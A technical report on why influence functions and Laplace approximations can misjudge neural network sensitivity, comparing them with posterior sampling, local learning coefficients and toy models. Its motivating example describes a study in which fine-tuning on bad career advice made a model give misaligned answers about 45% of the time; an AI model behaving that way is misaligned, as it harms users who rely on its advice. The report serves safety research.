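# When local linear approximations mislead about model sensitivity in safety analyses

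## What linear, quadratic and Laplace estimates compute, and what sampling computes

A sensitivity analysis of a neural network predicts how the network would behave if a training document, a weight, or an activation inside one layer had been different. AI safety researchers use these analyses to find out what causes a bad behaviour and what would remove it. The direct method is to make the change and look at the result. Another method, which takes less compute, is to calculate a few derivatives at a single point, the finished network, and extrapolate from them. How well this approximates the direct method depends largely on the shape of the training error around the trained weights, which in neural networks makes extrapolation difficult.

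Fine-tuning a language model on narrowly bad advice can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples responsible. After fine-tuning on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, their model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. They scored every example with an estimate built from gradients and curvature. When they removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained again, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random 20% barely changed it.

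So the scores were informative, but we know this only because the team retrained the model. Each filtered dataset took 12 new training runs (four initialisations times three orderings of the data), because training is random and one run proves little. Testing each of the 5,900 examples separately would take 70,800 runs, for one behaviour and one small dataset, and testing every possible subset is infeasible. For the documents in a pretraining corpus, even a single check usually takes too much compute, so people mostly rely on the derivatives where nobody can check them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) calls verification by retraining large models computationally prohibitive, and notes that this leaves the field without a reliable way to judge improvements.

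### Slope and curvature at one point

Write w for the list of all d weights, ℓᵢ(w) for the error on training example i, and L(w), the loss, for the average of those errors over the n training examples. Training ends at some setting w*. The gradient DL is the list of slopes of L, one per weight. The Hessian H is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives at w*. For a small displacement v the Taylor expansion reads

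L(w* + v) = L(w*) + DL(w*)·v + ½ vᵀHv + terms of third order and higher.

The linear, or first-order, estimate of the loss stops the Taylor expansion at the slope term, and the quadratic estimate also includes the curvature term, which uses the Hessian H. At a true minimum the slope is zero, so the curvature term is the first that can describe how the loss changes. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue μ is the curvature along its eigenvector, so a step of length s from the minimum in that direction raises the quadratic estimate of the loss by ½μs².

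Safety questions usually concern some quantity φ(w) other than L, such as the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. φ has its own expansion, which begins φ(w*) + Dφ(w*)·v. The same calculation applies to a change in an internal activation, with the activation replacing the weights.

The Fisher information matrix F is closely related to H, but it describes how fast the model's predictions change rather than how fast the loss does. The divergence between the predictions at w* and those at w* + v is about ½ vᵀFv. F never has negative eigenvalues, while H can have them at any point that is not a minimum. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) follows the usual practice of replacing H with its Gauss–Newton version, which omits the part of H that can have negative eigenvalues and, for common losses, equals F. A network with seven billion weights has a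 Hessian with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too many to store, so approximations such as EK-FAC work layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices.

### The influence function

Suppose the training data change so that the loss becomes L + hΔL, where h is the size of the change. Dropping example i means ΔL = −ℓᵢ and h = 1/n. Shifting the data towards some other distribution means that ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. Suppose too that the minimum moves smoothly, to a point w(h). The slope at the new minimum is still zero:

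DL(w(h)) + h DΔL(w(h)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to h at h = 0 gives H w′(0) + DΔL(w*) = 0, so the weights move at the rate −H⁻¹DΔL(w*). The chain rule then gives the response of φ:

dφ/dh = −Dφ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ DΔL(w*).

This is the influence function, a tool from robust statistics. The derivation assumed that H is invertible, that w* is a minimum, and that the retrained model lands on the shifted version of the same minimum. These assumptions all hold for strongly convex problems, such as logistic regression with a weight penalty, but neural networks generally satisfy none of them. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that influence estimates agreed closely with retraining for logistic regression of this kind.

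Because the formula is linear in ΔL, the estimate for removing 1,180 examples (the 20% in the bad-advice experiment) is the sum of 1,180 separate estimates, all computed at the original w*. This sum cannot capture interactions between documents. If two documents teach the same thing, deleting either one may have little effect while deleting both has a large effect.

### The posterior, and an identity without a Hessian

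The other route replaces the single point w* with a cloud of weight settings that are all about as good. The posterior at inverse temperature t is the probability distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−tL(w)) π(w),

where π is a prior. A larger t concentrates it on lower loss. When L is an average negative log-likelihood and t = n, this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. Write ⟨φ⟩ for the average of φ over the cloud.

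Now change the data as before. The average becomes the integral of φ exp(−t(L + hΔL))π, divided by the same integral without φ. Differentiating the top brings down a factor −tΔL and yields −t⟨φΔL⟩. Differentiating the bottom yields +t⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩. Together:

d⟨φ⟩/dh = −t Cov(φ, ΔL).

Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, take this identity from statistical physics, where it is called the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. Under this theorem, how a system fluctuates when left alone determines how it responds to a push. They divide the response by t and call the result a susceptibility. When φ is the loss on one example and the change is a reweighting of another, the same covariance is the Bayesian influence function (BIF) of Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. The identity does not use the inverse of H and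 holds whether or not H has one.

The covariance gives an exact derivative, but multiplying it by a large h is still a linear extrapolation, as with the influence function. The derivative also describes the average over the sampled networks, rather than the single network a developer ships.

### Why the two agree when the curvature is invertible

The Laplace approximation connects them. Replace L near w* by its quadratic expansion and ignore the prior. Then exp(−tL) becomes exp(−½t vᵀHv) up to a constant, which is a Gaussian centred on w* with covariance H⁻¹/t. Expand φ and ΔL to first order as well. Constants drop out of a covariance, so

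Cov(φ, ΔL) ≈ Dφ(w*)ᵀ ⟨vvᵀ⟩ DΔL(w*) = (1/t) Dφ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ DΔL(w*).

Multiplying by −t cancels the factors of t and gives the influence function. The terms the approximation neglects shrink like 1/t, provided H is invertible and stays fixed as t grows.

In the eigenvector directions of H the matrix product turns into a sum with one term per direction:

−Σᵢ (1/μᵢ) (∂ᵢφ) (∂ᵢΔL).

Each direction has weight 1/μᵢ, so the flattest ones dominate. With equal slopes, a direction of curvature 0.01 counts a thousand times as much as one of curvature 10. Elliott and Murfet explain that the posterior spreads furthest where the loss rises most slowly, so the fluctuations are largest there. Along a flat direction, the model's answer on one example can change with almost no increase in loss on the others, and a small change in the data is enough to move the model a long way. Because the weight is only a multiplier,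 a flat direction adds nothing if φ does not vary along it.

The quadratic approximation is also least accurate in the low-curvature directions, where the estimate puts its largest weights. Along a direction with curvature μ, the Gaussian has a typical width s, with s² = 1/(tμ). Suppose the true loss contains a fourth-order term cs⁴ in addition to ½μs². At that width, the ratio of the fourth-order term to the quadratic one is 2c/(tμ²). For μ = 10, this ratio is negligible at any reasonable t. For μ = 0.01, the same c and t give a ratio a million times larger.

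If φ has zero slope at w*, as the training loss does, the influence function is exactly zero, but the covariance generally is not. Elliott and Murfet work out the next term for this case and find that it is again weighted by inverse eigenvalues and involves the third derivatives of L, which a quadratic approximation of the loss omits.

### Why networks are degenerate, and what damping does about it

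Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow the standard division of statistical models into regular and singular. A regular model has a Fisher matrix with strictly positive eigenvalues everywhere, and no two weight settings give the same predictions. Every other model is singular, and neural networks are a prime example. One cause is the scaling symmetry of ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying all the weights going into such a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. A curve of settings with identical loss therefore runs through w*, and the curvature along it is zero. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) conclude in *The Loss Kernel* that this matters for interpretability, because the size of an individual weight or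 gradient may merely reflect which equivalent setting training happened to reach.

The Hessian can cause problems even without exact symmetries. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) describes a deep network's Hessian as typically having a few large eigenvalues, with the vast majority near zero. Training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum, so some eigenvalues can be negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) states that the influence formula is undefined under these conditions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already noted that when the Hessian is singular, there is no unique response to a change in the data.

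The standard remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant δ to every eigenvalue, usually after replacing H with its Gauss–Newton version so that no eigenvalue is negative. The weight 1/μ then becomes 1/(μ + δ), which is almost unchanged for directions with curvature far above δ and about 1/δ for all directions with curvature far below it. Bae and colleagues show that the damped formula is the linear estimate for retraining with an extra penalty ½δ|w − w*|² for moving away from the trained weights.

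If most eigenvalues lie below δ, the damped inverse is close to (1/δ) times the identity matrix. This removes most of the curvature correction, leaving little more than the dot product of two gradients. *An Isotropic Approach* cites experiments on language models where this happened, including one on a model with 13 billion weights. In the bad-advice experiment, Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than plain gradient similarity at picking examples to remove. That result is consistent with the same effect, but it is weak evidence because a crude approximation of the curvature would produce much the same result.

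Another option is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and discards the rest. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) justify it without assuming a single minimum. They differentiate through the training process and prove that, after long enough training, the sensitivity of the final weights converges to the pseudo-inverse formula plus a component that lies in the zero-curvature directions and depends on the history of the run. For a small network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the quantities they measured hardly varied in those directions, so omitting that component made little difference. One of the theorem's conditions is that the nonzero eigenvalues keep a minimum distance from zero, which is hard to reconcile with so many of them being near zero.

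For a direction with μ = 0, the plain formula gives a weight of infinity, damping gives 1/δ, and the pseudo-inverse gives 0. All three weights are conventions and contain no information about the loss's shape along that direction, which comes from its third- and fourth-order terms.

Sampling needs a restraint too, because a cloud with nothing to hold it in the flat directions would drift far from the network under study. The localized posterior adds a Gaussian pull of strength γ towards w*:

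p(w) ∝ exp(−tL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

Its Laplace approximation has covariance (tH + γI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. This equals (1/t)(H + (γ/t)I)⁻¹, so to leading order the localized covariance gives the damped influence function with δ = γ/t. Kreer and colleagues derive this correspondence. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) repeats the derivation with a warning that the Laplace step is not strictly valid for real networks and should serve as intuition. The correspondence is still useful for setting up comparisons. When δ = γ/t, any remaining difference between a sampled answer and a Hessian-based one comes from the higher-order shape of L, approximations to H, or sampling error.

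### Counting the directions that the data pin down

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how degenerate a minimum w* is. Let V(a) be the volume of the set of weight settings near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance a. If the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in all d directions, this set is an ellipsoid whose radii shrink like √a, so V(a) is proportional to a^(d/2). At a degenerate minimum, the volume shrinks more slowly, like a^λ with λ < d/2 (up to logarithmic factors). A direction in which the loss rises like s⁴ with distance s contributes ¼ to λ, compared with ½ for a quadratic direction, and a direction in which the loss does not rise at all contributes nothing.

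Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the posterior as

λ̂ = t(⟨L⟩ − L(w*)),

with t = n/log n and the average taken over the localized posterior. The estimate is small if the loss hardly rises when the weights wander. For a purely quadratic loss it works out to ½ Σᵢ tμᵢ/(tμᵢ + γ): a direction counts for one half when tμ is much larger than γ, and for almost nothing when tμ is much smaller. Without the pull the sum is d/2, the value that the Laplace approximation gives for any invertible Hessian. A measured λ̂ far below d/2 suggests degeneracy, but a strong pull has the same effect, so γ has to be weak before the number says much about the loss.

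### How the sampling works

Nobody can evaluate a posterior average over billions of weights exactly. The usual tool is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which amounts to ordinary training steps with noise added. It starts at w* and repeats

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − (ε/2) [ t ĝ(wₖ) + γ(wₖ − w*) ] + noise,

where ĝ is the gradient of the loss on a random minibatch and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε for each weight. The first term in the brackets pushes downhill, more strongly for larger t. The second pulls back towards w*. The noise keeps the weights moving, so they settle into a cloud and not at a point. At each step the analyst records φ and the per-example losses, and at the end computes their covariances over all the steps, usually across several independent chains.

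The inverse temperature t and the localization strength γ are part of the definition of the posterior, so changing them changes what is being estimated. The step size ε is a numerical setting that ideally would not affect the answer, but in practice it does. For a quadratic loss and exact gradients, the chain's variance in a direction with total stiffness κ = tμ + γ is the correct value, 1/κ, multiplied by 1/(1 − εκ/4). The variance is therefore too large for any finite step, and it diverges as εκ approaches 4. This means the sharpest direction limits ε, while in the flattest direction the chain needs about 2/(εκ) steps to lose its dependence on the starting point. Together, these constraints require at least half as many steps as the ratio of the largest stiffness to the smallest, which is half a million steps when that ratio is a million.

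A chain that stops early has not spread out fully in the flat directions, so it underestimates their share of the covariance. This has a similar effect to a stronger pull in the posterior or heavier damping of the Hessian. Minibatch noise adds further error. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that the standard convergence guarantees for SGLD may not hold on singular models and that there is no rigorous rule for choosing t and γ. In principle, more draws reduce a sampler's random error, though they do not correct for a bad step size. The structural error of a method like EK-FAC remains however much data is used to fit it.

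### Four sources of disagreement

A low-compute estimate may disagree with a better reference for any of four reasons, and each calls for a different response.

1. The real change is not small. A derivative describes an infinitesimal push, and deleting a fifth of the training data is not one. Bae and colleagues saw the error from linearizing rise sharply as they removed a larger share of the examples. Better curvature does not cure this, and neither does sampling at the original posterior, since the covariance is a first derivative as well. Retraining on a few subsets of realistic size is the check.

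2. The curvature is zero, or nearly so, where it matters. This takes both a flat direction and a φ and ΔL that vary along it. The estimate then depends on δ more than on the network. A quick diagnostic is to change δ by a factor of ten: if the ranking of documents changes with it, the ranking was largely a product of the damping. An estimate that stays put may still be wrong for some other reason.

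3. The reference answers another question. Retraining from a fresh random start can end in a different minimum from the one that the formula describes. If the original run stopped early, retraining can also include extra learning that has nothing to do with the deleted example. Bae and colleagues found that mismatches of this kind, together with the pull that damping adds, outweighed the error of linearizing in every type of network they tried, at least for the removal of single examples. Randomness makes things worse. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and deleting one example from a large dataset shifts that distribution so slightly that many runs are needed to see it. A poor correlation with a single retrained model says little about the estimate.

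4. The sampler is wrong. A covariance from SGLD is itself an estimate, and a failed chain still returns a number. Too large a step inflates the spread in the sharp directions, and too short a chain shrinks it in the flat ones. Before blaming a Hessian-based estimate for disagreeing with a sampled one, an analyst can run the same sampler on a model whose exact answer is known, or at least halve the step size, double the chain length and see whether the covariance holds still.

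## Small models whose exact answer is known

For some models with one or two weights, the exact posterior can be worked out by hand. Comparing each estimate with it shows whether an error comes from missing curvature, the size of the change, or the sampler. These causes are hard to separate in a real network.

### One weight with no curvature

For a model with a single weight w, the loss L(w) = w⁴ has its minimum at w* = 0. The Hessian is the second derivative, 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so neither the influence function nor the Laplace approximation is defined there without damping.

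The posterior has no such difficulty. With a flat prior it is proportional to exp(−tw⁴), a bump with a flatter top and thinner tails than a Gaussian. Substituting x = t^(1/4)w removes t from the exponent, and the variance comes out as

⟨w²⟩ = [Γ(3/4)/Γ(1/4)]/√t ≈ 0.338/√t,

where Γ is the gamma function. At t = 100 the variance is 0.034, and the weight typically sits about 0.18 from zero.

The damped Laplace approximation replaces the missing curvature with δ, which gives a variance of 1/(tδ). At t = 100, δ = 0.01 gives a variance of 1, which is thirty times too large, and δ = 1 gives 0.01, which is about three times too small. A δ of 0.3 would be nearly right, but only at this t. The true variance falls as 1/√t while the approximation falls as 1/t, so at t = 1,000,000 the right δ is about 0.003.

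The exact posterior above omits the pull towards w* that damping represents, but including it barely changes the comparison. By the rule δ = γ/t, damping of 0.01 at t = 100 corresponds to γ = 1. Adding that pull to the exact posterior reduces its variance only from 0.0338 to 0.0331, because the quartic term provides nearly all the confinement. The Laplace approximation drops the quartic term and keeps only the pull, which lets the weight vary much more widely.

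The integral of exp(−tw⁴) over w is 1.813 t^(−1/4), and the negative derivative of its logarithm with respect to t is the average loss, ⟨L⟩ = 1/(4t). The local learning coefficient is therefore λ̂ = t⟨L⟩ = ¼ at every t. The Laplace approximation gives ½ for one weight, and the quadratic formula with a pull gives 0 because directions without curvature contribute nothing to it.

Real Hessians more often have tiny eigenvalues than exact zeros, but a tiny eigenvalue can cause much the same error. Let L = 0.005w² + w⁴, so that μ = 0.01. The Hessian is invertible and the LLC is formally ½. At t = 100, however, the posterior is identical to the one with the pull γ = 1, so the variance is 0.033, whereas the undamped Laplace approximation gives 1, and λ̂ is 0.26. The quadratic term dominates only when μ√t is well above 1, which here means t well above 10,000.

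### Tilting the loss

If the data change so that the loss becomes w⁴ − hw, with h = 0.004, the derivative 4w³ − h vanishes at w = (h/4)^(1/3), so the minimum moves from 0 to 0.1. Because the shift is proportional to the cube root of h, a change one-eighth as large still moves the minimum half as far. The cube root has infinite slope at h = 0, so there is no finite derivative on which to base a linear estimate.

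Damping still gives a finite estimate. The damped influence function predicts a shift of h/δ, which for h = 0.004 is 0.4 when δ = 0.01 and 0.004 when δ = 1. The true shift is 0.1, so changing δ alone moves the prediction from four times too large to 25 times too small. Setting δ = 0.04 would give exactly 0.1, but for h = 0.0005 the correct δ would be 0.01.

Bae and colleagues interpret damping as retraining with a penalty of ½δw² for moving the weight, which explains part of this. With δ = 1, the penalized minimum is at 0.004, so the estimate is accurate for retraining that hardly lets the weight move. With δ = 0.01, the penalized minimum is at 0.092, so the estimate of 0.4 is wrong for the penalized problem too.

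The covariance method does not need δ. It gives the response of the posterior mean as −t Cov(w, −w) = t⟨w²⟩ = 0.338√t, and multiplying this by h gives the predicted shift. We can compare this prediction with the shift found by computing the mean of the tilted posterior directly.

| t | Shift predicted from the exact covariance | True shift of the posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0135 | 0.0135 |
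| 10,000 | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.35 | 0.100 |

At t = 100 the prediction is right to within 0.1%. The cloud of weights is 0.18 wide, so a shift of 0.0135 keeps it in the region where the covariance was measured. At t = 1,000,000 the cloud is only 0.018 wide, and the tilt moves it more than five widths, into a steep part of the quartic that the original cloud barely reached, so the prediction is 13 times too large. The linear response is reliable only while h·t^(3/4) is well below 1. Its value is 0.13 in the first row, 4 in the second and 126 in the third.

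All the covariances in the table are exact, so a better sampler would only estimate 1.35 more precisely. Perfect sampling resolves the degeneracy but does not make the change in the data smaller. Lowering t does not solve the problem either. At t = 100 the prediction for the posterior mean is correct, but retraining to the minimum would move the weight by 0.1, seven times the predicted distance.

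### Two weights

The loss (u + v)² is degenerate in a milder way. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and the loss is exactly constant along the zero-eigenvalue direction, where u rises as v falls by the same amount. The model has two weights but an LLC of ½, because the data determine only their sum.

Damping causes little error here if everything of interest depends only on u + v. Tilting the loss by −h(u + v) moves u + v by 0.5h, and the damped formula with δ = 0.01 gives 0.4988h. The scaling symmetry of ReLU units is a similar case. Moving along it leaves the model's output unchanged for every input, so the loss is also unchanged, whatever the data.

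Other flat directions exist only because of the particular training data. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) distinguish these local degeneracies from the global symmetries and give the dead ReLU as an example. If no training input activates a unit, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so changing them does not affect the training loss. The loss on new data that activate the unit does vary with those weights, and the damped estimate depends on δ again. This problem seems especially likely to arise in safety questions about rare or unusual inputs.

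The third example is the loss u²v², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its minima form a cross, and the whole Hessian vanishes at the centre. *Evidence bounds in singular models* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer, 2020) uses an example of Watanabe's that has this loss after a change of variables. In it, a neural network with two weights predicts y as θ₁ tanh(θ₂x), and the true answer is always zero.

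The LLC at the centre of the cross is ½, the same as for (u + v)². But the volume of low-loss settings shrinks like √a·log(1/a) as the tolerance a goes to zero, and the logarithm makes the LLC hard to measure. For weights confined to the square from −1 to 1, the exact average loss gives

λ̂ ≈ ½ − 1/(log t + 1.96).

The estimate is 0.35 at t = 100, 0.41 at t = 10,000 and 0.44 at t = 1,000,000. To come within 1% of ½, t would have to be about 10⁸⁶. This calculation assumes perfect sampling, so the shortfall comes from the estimator. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses u² and u²v² as calibration cases, with t = 10,000. Anyone running such a test has to allow for the logarithm before attributing a shortfall to the sampler.

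### Watanabe's formula

All of these cases fit one formula. Let Z(t) be the integral of exp(−tL) over the weights near a minimum where L = 0. If H is invertible, the Laplace approximation gives

Z(t) ≈ (2π/t)^(d/2) / √(det H).

A single zero eigenvalue makes the determinant zero and the right-hand side infinite. Sumio Watanabe, the statistician who founded singular learning theory, proved that in general

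Z(t) ≈ C t^(−λ) (log t)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number that counts how many directions tie for the slowest rate of shrinkage. The quartic has λ = ¼ and m = 1, and u²v² has λ = ½ and m = 2.

In statistics, the formula describes the marginal likelihood, the probability of the data averaged over the prior. For n data points and a best weight setting w₀,

−log(marginal likelihood) = nL(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder.

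The Laplace version replaces λ log n with (d/2) log n and has no log log n term. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe Watanabe's result as a more general Laplace approximation, which reduces to the usual one only when λ = d/2 and m = 1. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ also determines the expected generalization error of Bayesian learning, which is λ/n to leading order.

In *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, Drton and Plummer (2013) simulate a mixture of two bell curves with three unknowns, the two centres and the mixing weight. They computed the marginal likelihood for sample sizes n from 50 to 100, 200 times at each size. They then plotted twice the log of its ratio to the likelihood under the true distribution against log n. The slope should be −2λ, and counting parameters gives λ = 3/2, so a slope of −3. When the data came from two separate bell curves,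 the slope was −2.98. When they came from a single bell curve, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 that the singular theory predicts. The model was the same in both cases, but λ fell from 3/2 to 3/4 because the data came from a different distribution.

They also point out that λ is not a continuous function of the true distribution. A mixture with two distinct centres has λ = 3/2, however close the centres are. The same problem arises for the quartic with a little added curvature, where the asymptotic value may apply only with more data than anyone has.

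The theorem requires that the weights, or at least the set of best settings, lie in a bounded region. It also requires the log-likelihood to be analytic in the weights, so it does not apply directly to ReLU networks. *Math for AI safety* adds that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning and does not transfer directly to stochastic gradient descent. This limit matters less for the sampled estimates in this report, which refer to a posterior anyway, but it matters a good deal when someone uses λ to explain what training did.

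The estimator λ̂ goes back to Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which showed how to get the leading terms of the marginal likelihood from the average loss at t = n/log n. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) notes that this average lacks the log log n term. When m is above 1, the difference between the criterion and the marginal likelihood therefore keeps growing with n, though very slowly.

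### Splitting off the quadratic part

The Laplace approximation need not be thrown out entirely. Elliott and Murfet describe a standard result, the splitting lemma, which isolates the part where it works. If the Hessian has rank r, there are coordinates near w* in which

L = ½ Σᵢ μᵢuᵢ² + g(v),

with r coordinates u that have curvature and d − r coordinates v that have none. The remainder g begins with terms of third order or higher. The integral over u is Gaussian to leading order, so the Laplace formula handles it and it contributes r/2 to λ. Everything difficult is in g. For L = u² + v⁴ the two parts add up to ½ + ¼ = ¾.

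These coordinates are usually curved, and treating them as straight gives wrong answers. Consider the loss (u + v²)². It is exactly zero along the parabola u = −v², so in the right coordinates g vanishes and λ is ½. But the Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, and along the flat eigenvector, the v-axis, the loss rises like v⁴, which would again suggest λ = ¾. Plotting a network's loss along the flat eigenvectors of its Hessian to look for higher-order structure can therefore show the loss rising even when it stays constant along a curve tangent to them.

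Watanabe handled g with a theorem of Heisuke Hironaka from algebraic geometry. It guarantees that the region can be covered by one or more pieces, each with new coordinates in which the loss is a product of even powers, x₁^(2k₁)·x₂^(2k₂) and so on. Changing coordinates also distorts volume by a factor that behaves like x₁^(h₁)·x₂^(h₂) and so on. Within each piece, λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and m is the number of times that smallest value occurs. The example x²y⁴ needs no change of coordinates, and its candidates are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

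Finding the coordinates is the obstacle. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, give what they believe is the first algorithm that always finds the exact λ for a polynomial in two variables. They applied it to small networks that use the same two-weight layer up to five times. With squared activations, λ falls from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five, so the deeper networks are far more degenerate even though they have the same number of weights.

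They ran SGLD on the same networks, and every estimate it returned was too low. The error was 9.7% with one layer and 75.2% with five. They used the same settings throughout and caution that such estimates are sensitive to them. The chains were probably too short to spread out to where the loss rises. With a step size of ε = 0.00001 and a pull of γ = 1, a chain needs about 2/(εγ) = 200,000 steps to become independent of its starting point in a direction without curvature, and these chains ran for 10,000.

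### Deep linear networks as a test for samplers

Deep linear networks are closer to real networks than a model with two weights is. They are layered networks without the nonlinear activations, so they multiply an input x by one matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss is highly degenerate because many different sets of matrices have the same product. With two layers of one weight each, u and v, and a target of zero, the loss is u²v² up to a constant.

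In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the smallest LLC that any minimum of such a network can have, which made exact comparisons possible at a realistic scale. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, used it to check the SGLD estimator of Lau and colleagues on networks of up to 100 million weights, and found close agreement. However, they measured the LLC at randomly chosen minima, where Aoyagi's formula gives only a lower bound. In small ReLU networks, whose exact LLC is not known, they compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and rejects some proposed moves to correct for step-size error. The two samplers agreed across dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000.

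Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed minima whose true LLC they could calculate. Aoyagi's formula is exact at the most degenerate minima, which they call special, and their networks for these had roughly 100,000 to 100 million weights. Generic minima are usually less degenerate, and computing their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which limited these networks to about 10,000 weights.

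In their main experiments, Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers over a range of step sizes on 100 random problems with a million data points each. They ran every chain for 50,000 steps from the known minimum with γ = 1 and used only the last tenth for the estimate, λ̂, which they compared with the true λ. They also checked how often each sampler ranked two networks correctly by λ, since many researchers only look at whether the LLC went up or down.

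Plain SGLD uses one step size for every weight. That step size must be small enough for the steepest direction, which slows movement along flat ones. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD divides each weight's step size by the recent size of its gradient, so weights with small gradients get larger step sizes.

Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of runs at those step sizes broke down numerically. The RMSProp version and a related one based on the Adam optimizer were accurate over a wider range, varied less between runs, and ordered networks correctly more often. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million weights, narrower at 100 million, and doubtful at 100,000.

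In the smaller networks, plain SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic minima but too low at special ones, and a larger step size mostly caused more runs to fail. The slow logarithm from u²v² is unlikely to explain the low estimates, even though the special minima have m above 1, because the RMSProp and Adam versions used the same estimator and came out slightly high there. Those versions also systematically overestimated at generic minima, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why. The preconditioned samplers are therefore better overall, but not accurate enough to serve as a reference standard.

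How a sampler behaves at a bad setting may matter more to a safety analyst than how accurate it is at a good one. When the step size is too large, the RMSProp sampler fails visibly: its loss spikes, and its estimates are orders of magnitude above d/2, the upper bound on the true LLC. The Adam version gets worse gradually, without an obvious sign. Plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong values, with nothing in the output to indicate the error. Hitchcock and Hoogland report this behaviour of SGLD in a small language model, where they had no exact value to compare against and could only check whether estimates at different step sizes agreed. The low values at special minima are firmer evidence because the true LLC is known there.

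None of this has a full theoretical explanation. The published guarantees for SGLD require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance, or some similar limit. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so the guarantees do not apply when N is 2 or more. The quartic loss w⁴ shows how a sampler can diverge and why it often doesn't. Without the noise, one SGLD step takes w to w(1 − 2εtw²). If |w| is greater than 1/√(εt), the step overshoots zero and lands farther from it than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. At t = 100 and ε = 0.001, this boundary is at 3.2, about 17 standard deviations out, which no practical run will reach. At ε = 0.1, it is at 0.32, less than two standard deviations out, and the chain soon diverges.

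This benchmark never tests a sampler on a shape like the quartic, which caused the trouble at the start of this section, so success on it is only partly reassuring. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that in deep linear networks λ is always half the number of independent constraints that the minima satisfy locally, while in other models it can be lower. The quartic has one constraint, w = 0, but its λ is ¼ rather than ½. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) looked for such shapes in a small trained network, where a direction along which the loss rises like s^(2k) should contribute 1/(2k) to λ. SGLD restricted to one block of the network gave a stable λ̂ of 147 ± 2. When restricted to a single dead unit, it did not converge and returned a negative estimate, although a true LLC cannot be negative.

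A correct LLC also does not guarantee correct covariances, which a sensitivity analysis uses. For the loss (u + v)², the average loss depends only on how far u + v has spread. A chain that has sampled u + v properly but hardly moved along the flat line therefore still gives λ̂ = ½. However, its estimate of any covariance between quantities that vary along that line is far too small.

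## A network's posterior uncertainty: Laplace estimates against long sampling runs

A model that gives medical or security advice would be safer if it signalled when its answers were unreliable, especially on inputs unlike its training data. A single trained network often gives wrong answers with high confidence. Bayesian methods address this by averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior. The training data force these networks to make similar predictions on familiar inputs, but their predictions can differ on unfamiliar ones, which makes the average less confident. The Laplace approximation is an appealing way to draw such networks because it needs only the trained weights and an estimate of the loss's curvature around them.

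In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods, including Laplace, on Qwen3 models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each original weight matrix and adds the product BA of two thin trainable matrices, so the posterior needs to cover only these "adapter" weights. In one experiment, they fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight vision model to answer questions about radiology images, then added noise to the test images. At the highest noise level, the ordinary fine-tuned model stayed confident on the questions it got wrong, while the Laplace version and three other Bayesian versions were much less confident. But temperature scaling, which rescales the model's confidence by a single fitted number, was competitive with all of them.

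Laplace did worse when the uncertainty had to guide a decision. Each model was first trained on ten labelled examples, then repeatedly retrained after labels were added for the ten examples with the most uncertain predictions. Every Bayesian method except Laplace assigned higher probability to the correct test answers than the non-Bayesian methods did. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature. They also found that Laplace performed inconsistently across datasets and used a lot of memory. Their benchmark includes no long sampling run for comparison, so its results don't distinguish a bad approximation of the posterior from an unhelpful posterior. Distinguishing them requires experiments on smaller networks.

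### Fitting the Gaussian

Fitting a Laplace approximation to a trained network takes four steps.

1. Train the network as usual, normally with a penalty on large weights, to reach w*.

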